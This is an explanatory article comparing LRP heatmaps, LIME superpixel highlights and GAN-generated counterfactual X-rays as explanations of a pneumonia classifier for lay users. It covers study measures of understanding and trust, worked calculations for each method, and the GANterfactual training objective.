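# Comparing LRP, LIME and counterfactual image explanations for lay users of medical image classifiers

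## The three explanations and what the studies measure

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories. Medical classifiers sort X-rays, scans or photographs of skin. Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numbers, instead of following rules that a person wrote. The output is usually a label and a probability, with no reason given. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to explain such outputs. For an image classifier, the explanation is usually another picture.

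Suppose a classifier receives a chest X-ray and returns a probability of 0.9 that the lungs show pneumonia. Beside the X-ray, the program displays a second picture meant to explain the decision. The viewer has no medical training and probably does not know that healthy lung is dark on an X-ray, or that pneumonia mostly appears as opacity, a whitish cloudiness over parts of the lung. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) put online participants in this position with three kinds of explanatory picture.

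### What the viewer sees

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the classifier's output score back through the network until every pixel has a share of it. The viewer sees the X-ray overlaid with colour, which is stronger on pixels that contributed more to the score.

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the classifier's resulting outputs. The viewer sees a few highlighted patches with clear borders. Each patch is a superpixel, a small group of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME treats as one unit. Mertes and colleagues displayed the five most important superpixels.

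LRP and LIME both produce heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which are overlays marking the parts of an image that counted towards the classifier's decision. They can also mark areas that counted against it, but Mertes and colleagues left those out because people in their pilot study found them highly confusing.

A counterfactual image is a second X-ray, without an overlay, of what looks like the same chest, with the same ribs and outline, altered so that the classifier puts it in the other class. The lungs are clearer if the classifier's original answer was pneumonia and cloudier if it was healthy. The image is produced by a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Mertes and colleagues gave viewers a slider that gradually blended the original into the altered version, and the same slider faded the heatmaps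 in and out.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image decided the classification, but not what about them mattered. If a classifier labels one X-ray pneumonia and another healthy, both heatmaps could highlight the lower part of the right lung and look almost identical, since cloudiness and its absence appear in the same places. The viewer has to work out whether the classifier responded to brightness, shape, an edge or a shadow, and someone without medical training has little to go on. A counterfactual shows how the lung would have to change to get the other label, so the viewer sees it clear or cloud over and doesn't have to infer what mattered.

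A counterfactual image does not mark where it differs from the original, so the viewer has to spot the difference between two grey images and trust that nothing irrelevant changed along with the lungs. Pneumonia also suits counterfactuals because it appears as opacity, which is a matter of texture. If a decision depended on the position of an object in the image, a heatmap might convey most of the relevant information. Mertes and colleagues decline to generalise from pneumonia to tasks of that kind.

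### Who counts as a lay user

A lay user here means a person without medical training, whatever their experience with computers. Of the 118 people whose answers Mertes and colleagues analysed, eight reported experience in healthcare and 43 reported experience with AI.

Researchers have in mind patients, or people who use a phone to check a mole, but they mostly recruit online workers who complete short paid tasks through a crowdwork platform. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers in which researchers tried to match people's trust to what a system can do. Forty contained online studies, all but one of which recruited through such platforms, and the survey found no field studies.

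Online workers are a fair substitute for patients when the question is whether a picture makes sense to someone who cannot read an X-ray, because most workers know as little radiology as most patients do. They may be a poorer substitute when the question is about trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Wischnewski and colleagues infer that trust plays no part when the outcome is irrelevant to the person. A worker who judges a stranger's X-ray risks losing a small bonus, while a patient risks going untreated for an illness that the classifier missed. The two therefore seem likely to mean different things by the same answer to a question about trust, though this is an inference from the definition and these authors did not measure it.

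Study participants also differ from patients in more ordinary ways. Mertes and colleagues admitted only native English speakers from four countries, excluded colour-blind people because the heatmaps rely on colour, and required everyone to pass a quiz on how to read the pictures. A clinic cannot screen its patients like this. The online participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) all had at least a bachelor's degree, and the paper adds that researchers cannot fully verify how much effort people make at home. A quiz and a bonus may make participants study an explanation harder than a patient would, while having no personal stake may have the opposite effect.

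### What the studies ask

Several of the measures are meant to assess the viewer's mental model, which is their idea of what information the classifier uses and how it classifies an image. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do and say.

The most common measure is a prediction task, also called forward simulation. The participant sees an X-ray with its explanation and answers a question such as "Will the AI classify this image as pneumonia or not pneumonia?" The score is the share of answers that match the classifier's actual decision, which participants don't see until they have answered. Predicting the classifier's decision differs from diagnosing the patient, because when the classifier is wrong, the correct prediction is the wrong diagnosis. People easily confuse the two. Participants in the pilot study by Mertes and colleagues often projected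 their own reasoning onto the AI, so in the main study each person first gave their own diagnosis and then a separate prediction.

Right-or-wrong scoring counts every wrong guess equally, however strongly the classifier favoured its own answer. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues studied participants' predictions of a game-playing program's moves. They measured each error as the gap between the program's score for the move it made and its score for the move the participant expected. Applied to X-rays, this method would score a wrong guess as 0.10 if the classifier had given pneumonia 0.55 and healthy 0.45, but as 0.96 if it had given them 0.98 and 0.02.

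A free description is another way to measure a user's mental model. After the prediction task, Mertes and colleagues asked participants, "What do you think the AI pays attention to when it predicts pneumonia?", and then asked the same about healthy lungs. Raters checked each written answer for the feature that drives the decision, in this case the cloudiness or clarity of the lungs. An answer that named only a region, such as the spine or the abdomen, did not identify that feature.

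*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system or process. Its questionnaire asks users to rate their agreement, on a five-level scale, with seven statements such as "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail." Many studies use this scale or an adaptation of it, although Baer and colleagues point out that it lacks psychometric validation, the statistical checking that a questionnaire measures one thing consistently.

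Stated trust is also a rating. Mertes and colleagues measured it with two statements from an existing questionnaire, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the AI system". Agreeing with the second does not show that a person actually relies on the system. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and note that a person may trust a machine without using it, for instance because using it takes too much time.

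Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the system is right. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. A single rating can't be used to identify either, because four points out of five for a pneumonia classifier may be too high or too low, depending on how often the classifier errs. Wischnewski and colleagues therefore included a study in their survey only if the researchers had measured trust, specified the system's ability, and compared the two. A study that only compares trust with and without an explanation does not qualify. Researchers can ask "Would you follow the program's advice on this X-ray?" for a series of images and check whether people say yes more often when the classifier is right. They can also show one group a good classifier and another group a bad one. If an explanation raises trust in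 both classifiers by the same amount, it has increased trust without helping people judge how good the classifier is.

Hoffman and colleagues object to the idea of calibration itself because it treats trust as one quantity that settles at one proper level, whereas a user may have good reason to trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier paper by the same group, came closer to this view by adding a statement to the satisfaction scale about whether the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the tool. The item still records what users believe about their own judgement, and those beliefs may be wrong.

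### Why the measures can disagree

Someone can predict the classifier's answers well but describe the classifier badly. Baer and colleagues suggest that a participant may learn that a certain appearance under the highlighted region goes with a certain answer without grasping the rule behind it, or may grasp the rule but be unable to put it into words. Conversely, a viewer who writes "it looks for white areas" has named the right feature but may not know how much white it takes to change the decision. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method to probe mental models for this reason.

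Satisfaction can diverge from both. A heatmap that colours the lungs will seem sensible to anyone who knows that pneumonia is a lung disease, and may satisfy that person without teaching them anything. People often overestimate how well they understand complicated systems until someone asks them to explain one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites work by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental model. Ratings can therefore depend on whether people give them before or after a test. Mertes and colleagues handed out their questionnaires last, after participants had made a series of predictions and learned the AI's decision after each one, so the ratings may partly reflect how well participants felt they had done.

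It is not even clear whether an explanation should raise or lower trust. A viewer who notices that the classifier gives weight to the patient's armpits has understood something important and should trust it less, so a fall in stated trust can be a sign that the explanation worked.

All of these measures also differ from real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the prediction task a proxy because it forces people to attend to the AI and its explanation. In ordinary use people can ignore both, and they tend to save mental effort even when the stakes are high. Baer and colleagues accept this but defend the task as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that cannot help people predict the classifier under controlled conditions is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice. That defence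 seems right, but it gives more weight to failure on a prediction task than to success.

### Groups, guessing and effect size

Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one kind of explanation. Using separate groups prevents participants from applying what they learned from a counterfactual, which shows lungs clearing or clouding over, to the next heatmap and making the heatmap look more helpful than it is. Random assignment also tends to spread age, eyesight and experience with AI evenly, so a difference between groups larger than chance would produce probably comes from the explanations. However, no participant compares the explanations directly, so someone who rates a heatmap four out of five isn't rating it relative to a counterfactual. Buçinca and colleagues instead showed every participant both kinds of explanation in their own study, and half saw them in the opposite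 order.

Prediction scores need to be compared with the chance level, which is the average score from pure guessing. With two possible answers, and equal numbers of images that the classifier labels pneumonia and healthy, the chance level is 50%. Individual guessers' scores vary more around this level than group averages do. For example, about 7% of people who tossed a coin for each of 12 images would get nine or more right. If the classes are unbalanced, participants can also score above 50% without using the explanations. If the classifier labelled eight images out of ten as pneumonia, a participant who always answered "pneumonia" would score 80%.

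To express how far apart two groups are, researchers often use the effect size d (Cohen's d), the difference between the group means in units of their standard deviation:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores scatter around their group's mean, and "pooled" means that it combines the scatter of both groups. If one group averages 8 correct predictions out of 12, the other averages 7, and the pooled standard deviation is 2, then d is (8 − 7) / 2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the better group score above the other group's average, and a d of 0.8 means that about 79% do.

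Because d has no units, it allows a rough comparison between differences in prediction scores and differences in trust ratings. However, it doesn't show how high the scores are. If two groups average 50% and 60% correct, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, d is 1.0, but the better group still gets 40% of its predictions wrong.

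## How LRP and LIME produce a heatmap

LRP and LIME calculate their heatmaps differently, though the results can look similar. LRP uses the weights and intermediate results inside the network. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the image, so it works with any program that takes an image and returns a number.

### LRP: dividing the score among the pixels

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which splits a classifier's output into one contribution per pixel. LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass, in which the network classifies the image. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit holds one number, its activation. In the first layer, the activations are the pixel values. Each later unit multiplies the activations in the previous layer by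 its weights, which are numbers the network learned in training, and adds up the products. In many image classifiers, the unit then replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The last layer has one score for each class.

LRP takes the score of one class as its starting relevance. Bach and colleagues used the score before softmax in their experiments on handwritten digits. Softmax is the final step, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With the same choice, LRP would divide up the raw pneumonia score for the X-ray rather than its 0.9 probability of pneumonia.

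From there the program works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit's relevance is divided among the units below that fed it, and each lower unit adds up the amounts it receives. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance sums to the starting score. Keeping the total constant does not determine how much each unit should get. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, so two programs can both run LRP on the same decision and draw different heatmaps.

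The simplest formula, the z-rule, gives each unit the same share of the relevance as it had of the input:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ) · Rₖ

Here j is a unit in the lower layer and k is a unit in the layer above. The activation of j is aⱼ, and wⱼₖ is the weight on the connection from j to k, so aⱼwⱼₖ is j's contribution to k in the forward pass. The sum over i covers all the lower units that feed k, including j, and the sum over k covers all the units that j feeds. Rₖ is the relevance already assigned to k, and Rⱼ is the relevance the rule assigns to j. Many units also add a constant, the bias, which absorbs some of the relevance, but the example below has no biases.

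Suppose an image has two pixels, A with the value 2 and B with the value 1. Hidden unit 1 has a weight of 3 on A and 2 on B. Hidden unit 2 has a weight of −1 on A and 6 on B. The output has a weight of 1 on hidden unit 1 and −1 on hidden unit 2. The forward pass gives:

- hidden unit 1: 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8
- hidden unit 2: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 6 = 4
- output: 8 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 4

Under the z-rule, the output's relevance of 4 splits into 8/4 × 4 = 8 for hidden unit 1 and −4/4 × 4 = −4 for hidden unit 2. Pixel A supplied 6 of the 8 in hidden unit 1, so it gets 6/8 × 8 = 6 from that unit. It gets −2/4 × (−4) = 2 from hidden unit 2, which is positive because A reduced the activation of a unit that lowers the score. A's total is 8. Pixel B gets 2/8 × 8 = 2 from hidden unit 1 and 6/4 × (−4) = −6 from hidden unit 2, for a total of −4. The two totals add up to the output's relevance of 4, as they should.

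If B were zero, hidden unit 1 would fall to 6, hidden unit 2 would fall to zero, and the output would rise from 4 to 6, so B did count against the decision, as its negative relevance indicates. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out a shortcut. In a network with only ReLU activations, multiplying each pixel's value by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel gives the same result as the z-rule. Near this image the output equals 4A − 4B, which again gives 8 for A and −4 for B.

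The z-rule becomes erratic when contributions nearly cancel. If one input adds 100 to a unit and another subtracts 99, the unit's total is 1, and the rule passes down 100 times the unit's relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. The α1β0-rule avoids this by counting only positive contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ ) · Rₖ

Here wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The other symbols mean the same as before. The name comes from a more general formula that multiplies the shares of the positive contributions by α and those of the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. Setting β to zero removes the negative part.

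In the small network, only hidden unit 1 contributes positively to the output, so it receives the full relevance of 4 and hidden unit 2 receives none. Both pixels contribute positively to hidden unit 1, so A gets 6/8 × 4 = 3 and B gets 2/8 × 4 = 1.

| | Activation | Relevance under the z-rule | Relevance under the α1β0-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden unit 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
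| Pixel A | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Pixel B | 1 | −4 | 1 |

Pixel B lowered the score, yet the α1β0-rule credits it with a quarter of the evidence in favour. The rule ignores B's path through hidden unit 2, which accounted for most of B's negative effect, and keeps the path through hidden unit 1, where B raised the score slightly. Dropping negative contributions inside the network is therefore different from calculating them and then not displaying them. A program that colours only positive values would leave B blank under the z-rule but colour it faintly under the α1β0-rule.

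Still, the α1β0-rule has a rationale. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, recommends it as the default for hidden layers and derives it. Roughly, the derivation proportionally lowers all the inputs that excite a unit until the unit's value reaches zero, then gives each input the value that the unit lost through it. In the example, the output reaches zero when hidden unit 1 drops from 8 to 4, so that unit gets the whole 4. The derivation requires biases that are zero or negative, and repeating it through several layers relies on an approximation. The reasoning makes good sense for a single unit, but pixel B shows that the result for a whole network can be misleading.

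Bach and colleagues constructed a formula that satisfies conservation but gives every input the same sign as the output, and rejected it as unrealistic for many classification problems. The α1β0-rule also gives every input the same sign as the output when the starting score is positive.

Practitioners often combine rules. Mertes and colleagues used the z-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where each unit receives input from the whole layer below, and the α1β0-rule in the convolutional layers, where each unit receives input from a small neighbourhood. In the small network, using the z-rule for the upper step and the α1β0-rule for the lower one gives 6 for A and −2 for B. Combining rules can therefore still give some pixels negative relevance, and the display's designer has to decide how to handle them.

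### LIME: hiding patches and watching the output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for classifiers of any kind, including text classifiers. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels. It can use any segmentation algorithm, and a common choice is simple linear iterative clustering (SLIC), which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues developed in *SLIC Superpixels* (2010).

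SLIC describes each pixel with five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. It then groups the pixels with a version of k-means clustering, which places a number of centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The distance to a centre combines difference in colour with distance in the image, which keeps the patches compact and about equal in size. *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2012), the journal version, reports that the patches follow the boundaries in an image at least as well as those of earlier methods. But pixels on an X-ray differ only in brightness, and boundaries in brightness don't always match boundaries in the body, so a patch can include a piece of rib and some equally bright lung beside it.

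The areas that LIME highlights depend partly on how the image is segmented into patches, called superpixels. LIME's default segmentation algorithm is quickshift, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021). In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) ran LIME on biological images with quickshift, SLIC and two other algorithms, and compared the highlighted areas with areas that a person had marked as relevant. The highlighted areas differed strongly between algorithms, and quickshift matched the human markings least. This doesn't show which explanation was the most accurate, because the classifier may not have relied on the areas the person marked. *LIMEcraft* (2021) adds that noise in an image changes the sizes of the patches and therefore the areas that LIME marks. It describes automatic superpixels as unsafe for many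 medical images and lets users draw the patches themselves.

The program then makes many copies of the image, each with a different random set of patches hidden by a fill colour. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. The later default, which *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes, is the patch's own average colour, though a fixed colour such as black can be used instead. The choice could matter for pneumonia. If a patch lies entirely within an even, whitish cloud, filling it with its average colour leaves the cloud in place, and the classifier's output may hardly change. Black would remove the cloud but would look like clear lung, or perhaps unlike anything in the classifier's training data. These are inferences from how the fill works, and the size of the effect would depend on the classifier.

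Versions of LIME also differ in how they choose the number of patches to hide. Ribeiro and colleagues drew that number at random too, so some copies were nearly whole and others nearly blank. The sampling scheme in *Using Stratified Sampling* hides each patch independently with a probability of one half. With 50 patches, more than 95% of copies then have between 18 and 32 hidden, and almost none look much like the original. This is a drawback because LIME is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour close to the original image.

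The classifier processes every copy, and the program records its outputs. LIME then looks for a simple model that reproduces these outputs from nothing but the list of visible patches. Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

with

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

In these formulas, x is the original image and z is one of the altered copies. The list z′ has a 1 for each patch that is visible in that copy and a 0 for each hidden one. The classifier's output for the class being explained is f(z), and g(z′) is the simple model's estimate of it. For LIME on images, g is a weighted sum, w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ and so on, where w₁ is the weight of the first patch and w₀ is a baseline, which the original paper omits. The factor πₓ(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. It equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance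 between the two images and σ controls how fast a copy's influence fades with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and "argmin" means that the explanation ξ(x) is the g that makes the whole expression smallest.

In the original version, Ω rules out any model that uses more than K patches. *GLIME* (2023) gives the form that LIME solves in practice for images. Every patch keeps a weight, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This is ridge regression, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero.

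Suppose a chest X-ray has only three superpixels. A and B cover cloudy parts of the right lung, and C covers the left lung, which is clear. The program can try all eight combinations of hidden and visible superpixels. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the squared distance be the number of hidden superpixels, choose σ so that each hidden superpixel halves a copy's influence, and leave out the penalty.

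| Visible patches | Output for pneumonia, f(z) | Influence of the copy, πₓ(z) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.95 | 1/2 |
| A, C | 0.80 | 1/2 |
| B, C | 0.60 | 1/2 |
| A | 0.85 | 1/4 |
| B | 0.65 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| none | 0.25 | 1/8 |

Because this design is so regular, the best weight for a patch is the average output when the patch is visible minus the average when it is hidden, with both averages taking the influence of each copy into account. For A, the averages are:

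- visible: (1 × 0.90 + 1/2 × 0.95 + 1/2 × 0.80 + 1/4 × 0.85) / 2.25 = 0.883
- hidden: (1/2 × 0.60 + 1/4 × 0.65 + 1/4 × 0.20 + 1/8 × 0.25) / 1.125 = 0.483

The weight of A is therefore 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.20 for B and −0.05 for C, and the baseline is 0.38.

Hiding A alone lowers the output by only 0.30, from 0.90 to 0.60, and hiding B alone lowers it by 0.10. The fitted weights are larger because A and B can partly substitute for each other. If B is already hidden, hiding A lowers the output by 0.60. A weighted sum gives each region a single weight, whether or not the other is hidden, so each fitted weight falls between the region's two effects. Giving all eight copies equal influence would move the weights further from the effects measured on the original image, to 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B. The model also fits better near the original. It estimates 0.93 for the whole image,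 where the classifier gave 0.90, and 0.38 for the blank one, where the classifier gave 0.25.

Finally, LIME highlights the patches with the largest weights. If it is set to show two, the viewer sees A and B highlighted. Explaining one photograph took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes, because a large network had to classify every altered copy. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but it requires access to the network's weights, which a company may not want to release.

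### From numbers to a picture

Both methods produce a list of numbers, and whoever builds the display decides how to show them as an image. LRP assigns a value to every pixel, so its heatmaps can follow a thin line or break up into speckles. LIME assigns one value to each patch, and the patch's crisp outline comes from the segmentation. A viewer who takes that outline for the edge of the diseased area is reading too much into it.

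LIME displays also need a limit on the number of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues showed up to ten for photographs and suggested that the limit could depend on how much the user can handle. The limit applies whether the evidence is in one patch or spread over thirty. In the three-patch example, showing only one patch would leave out B, and showing two in the same colour would hide that A counted twice as much as B.

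Heatmaps have no standard colour scheme. Bach and colleagues used yellow and red for evidence for the class, blue for evidence against it, and green for almost no evidence. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applied LRP to images of tissue, also used red for evidence for the class and blue for evidence against it. Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared explanations of a skin-lesion classifier and used green for positive evidence in the LIME pictures. In their pictures from SHAP, another attribution method, green marks evidence for the class and red marks evidence against it. A red area can therefore be the strongest evidence for melanoma in one picture and evidence against it in another. Lay users can't tell which is meant from the heatmap alone, so they depend on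 a legend or a tutorial.

The strength of a colour is usually relative. Bach and colleagues divided all the values in a heatmap by the largest absolute value, which gives the most important pixel full colour however little it contributed. A score of 0.04 that splits into 0.03 and 0.01 then looks the same as a score of 4 that splits into 3 and 1. Few lay users would suspect that a strongly coloured heatmap can come from a low score. Bach and colleagues note that this scaling can make noise visible when the image contains none of the classes, and that dividing by the maximum over a set of images preserves the differences in strength.

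Some choices are made to improve how the heatmap looks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* suggests averaging the heatmaps of several slightly shifted copies of an image to remove "unaesthetic features". *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reports that α = 2 and β = 1, a setting that keeps negative evidence, produces "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". A sharper heatmap may well be easier to read, but its sharpness is not evidence that it describes the classifier better.

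The most consequential decision is probably whether to show evidence against the class. A display can colour it separately, calculate it but leave it blank, or use a rule that never produces it. Leaving it out is simpler because viewers then have only one colour to learn, and the pilot participants of Mertes and colleagues found negative values confusing. But some decisions make little sense without it, as the digit experiments of Bach and colleagues illustrate.

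### What a map of positive evidence leaves out

An attribution method gives each location only a single number, so a heatmap can't show what mattered there. In the LIME example, patch A could have the same weight of 0.40 whether the classifier responded to the cloudiness or to a hospital's marker in the corner. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues found this limit in all four attribution methods they examined, including LIME, and concluded that users could not work out rules from the pictures for simulating the model's decisions. They made this assessment themselves, mainly from the perspective of data scientists, and did not test it on users.

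LIME's highlighted patches are easier to interpret when they show a familiar object. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the highlighted patches include the fretboard. Anyone who knows guitars can see why the fretboard might cause that mistake, but a patch of lung offers a lay user no such familiar object. Patches also cannot explain a classifier's response to some properties of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no combination of visible and hidden patches can explain because the tint is everywhere. A classifier that responded to the overall brightness of an X-ray would pose the same problem.

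A heatmap can also highlight an area because something is absent from it. When Bach and colleagues applied LRP to networks that recognise handwritten digits, the blank space at the top of a 4 received strong positive relevance, because a stroke there would have made the digit a 9. Similarly, the evidence that lungs are healthy is largely the absence of cloudiness. A viewer who expects a highlighted area to contain something will search the clear lung for a finding that isn't there.

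A heatmap alone also doesn't show which class scored highest. LRP and LIME explain one class at a time, and lower-scoring classes have positive evidence too. For the guitar photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues made a separate picture of highlighted patches for each of the three highest-scoring classes, "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The patches alone don't show that "electric guitar" scored highest.

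The digits show what negative evidence could add. The middle horizontal stroke of a handwritten 3 counts in favour of both "3" and "8". The empty left side, where an 8 would have connecting strokes, counts for "3" and against "8". Without the negative part, the heatmap for "8" shows a coloured middle stroke and no sign that the network did not classify the digit as an 8. When Bach and colleagues inverted the pixels that counted most against "8", the network came to classify the 3s as 8s at some stages of the process, which shows that the negative pixels carry information about the decision.

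With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, the LIME weights for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed. In the three-patch example, the weights for "healthy" are −0.40 for A, −0.20 for B and 0.05 for C. A heatmap that shows only positive evidence therefore highlights A and B for pneumonia and C for "healthy", even though the classifier gave "healthy" a probability of only 0.10. A person who cannot tell cloudy lung from clear would see an X-ray with part of a lung marked in both cases, and could not tell which class each heatmap explains. A caption could name the class, but in a prediction task it would reveal the answer if the heatmap always explains the winning class.

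## How a counterfactual X-ray is generated

A counterfactual explanation needs a new X-ray, whereas a heatmap colours an existing one. According to Mertes and colleagues, the new X-ray should look as similar as possible to the original, but the classifier should put it in the other class. A copy of the original would meet the first requirement, and almost any X-ray from the other class would meet the second. It is harder to meet both with an image that the viewer can learn from.

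### Why changing the pixels directly fails

The obvious method is to adjust the original X-ray's pixels a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the pneumonia score, until the label changes. This usually works, but the viewer may see no difference between the two images. The X-rays that Mertes and colleagues used have 512 × 512 pixels, or 262,144, and tiny changes to that many pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's output.

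Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. For one X-ray with 262,144 pixels, the total is 2.20, which gives a 0.90 probability of pneumonia. Some weights are positive and some are negative, and their average size is 0.0025. Shifting each pixel by 0.004 in whichever direction lowers the total reduces it by 262,144 × 0.0025 × 0.004 = 2.62, to −0.42, and the probability drops to 0.40. A shift of 0.004 is about one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, so the two X-rays would look identical but get opposite labels.

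Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. It meets both requirements but explains nothing to a person. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. When an ordinary classifier guided the changes, the added signs of disease were hardly noticeable.

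One remedy is to train the classifier on adversarial examples until tiny changes no longer alter its decision, which makes it "adversarially robust". Pixel changes that flip its decision then have to be visible, but they may still look unrealistic. In retinal photographs, an earlier method of this kind hid diseased spots under artificial-looking blood vessels. When Ilanchezian and colleagues showed ophthalmologists sets of three images, one of them made by this method, the ophthalmologists picked out that image 90.4% of the time.

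Another approach uses parts of real images, for instance by swapping in a patch from a similar image in the other class. Mertes and colleagues object that methods relying on training images often produce either a different image or an unrealistic version of the original. They instead use a generator, a network that learns what a chest looks like from thousands of X-rays and can therefore make changes that resemble disease or health.

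### The training objective, term by term

GANterfactual extends CycleGAN, an existing design for translating one kind of image into another. CycleGAN needs only a collection of healthy X-rays and a separate collection of X-rays with pneumonia. Many other translation networks learn from pairs, which here would be X-rays of the same chest that differ only in whether pneumonia is present, and such pairs are rare.

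The system contains two generators. G turns a healthy X-ray, x, into one with pneumonia, and F turns an X-ray with pneumonia, y, into a healthy one. Each generator has a discriminator. D_Y returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether an image is a real pneumonia X-ray, and D_X does the same for healthy X-rays. Training adjusts all four networks according to an objective, a formula that adds up several penalties called losses.

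The adversarial loss makes the pictures realistic. For G it is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[ log D_Y(y) ] + E_x[ log(1 − D_Y(G(x))) ]

where E means the average over the training images. Training pushes D_Y to make this quantity large, by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. It pushes G to make the quantity small, by producing images that D_Y scores near 1. The same formula applies to F and D_X with the classes swapped. This loss alone doesn't tie the output to a particular patient. G could ignore its input and return the same convincing chest every time.

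The cycle-consistency loss addresses this by sending each image on a round trip:

L_cycle(G, F) = E_x[ ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ ] + E_y[ ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁ ]

The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute pixel-by-pixel differences between two images. If G replaced the patient's ribs with someone else's, F would be unlikely to restore the originals, so the loss would be high.

The identity loss gives each generator an image that already belongs to its target class and penalises any change:

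L_identity(G, F) = E_y[ ‖G(y) − y‖₁ ] + E_x[ ‖F(x) − x‖₁ ]

This discourages habits such as brightening every picture regardless of what it shows.

None of these terms compares an original directly with its counterfactual, so they enforce similarity only indirectly. In principle, G could change something irrelevant without increasing the cycle loss if F reliably changed it back. In the examples that Mertes and colleagues inspected, the main structure of the lungs stayed the same and the cloudiness changed, but the objective doesn't guarantee this for every image.

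The process so far does not use the classifier either. A plain CycleGAN translates images between the classes labelled in the dataset, so its counterfactuals would be reliable only if the classifier's predictions always matched those labels. The pneumonia classifier's predictions matched them for 91.7% of the test images. Even a perfect classifier might use only some of the features that distinguish the classes, and the translation would then also change features that had no influence on the decision.

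Mertes and colleagues therefore added a loss that depends on the classifier:

L_counter(G, F, C) = E_x[ ‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖₂² ] + E_y[ ‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖₂² ]

Here C returns two probabilities, the first for healthy and the second for pneumonia, and ‖ ‖₂² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose G alters a healthy X-ray and the classifier gives the result 0.7 for healthy and 0.3 for pneumonia. The decision has not changed, and the penalty is

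(0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98

If G learns to add more cloudiness and the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty falls to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

The complete objective is

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + 10 · L_cycle + 1 · L_identity + 1 · L_counter

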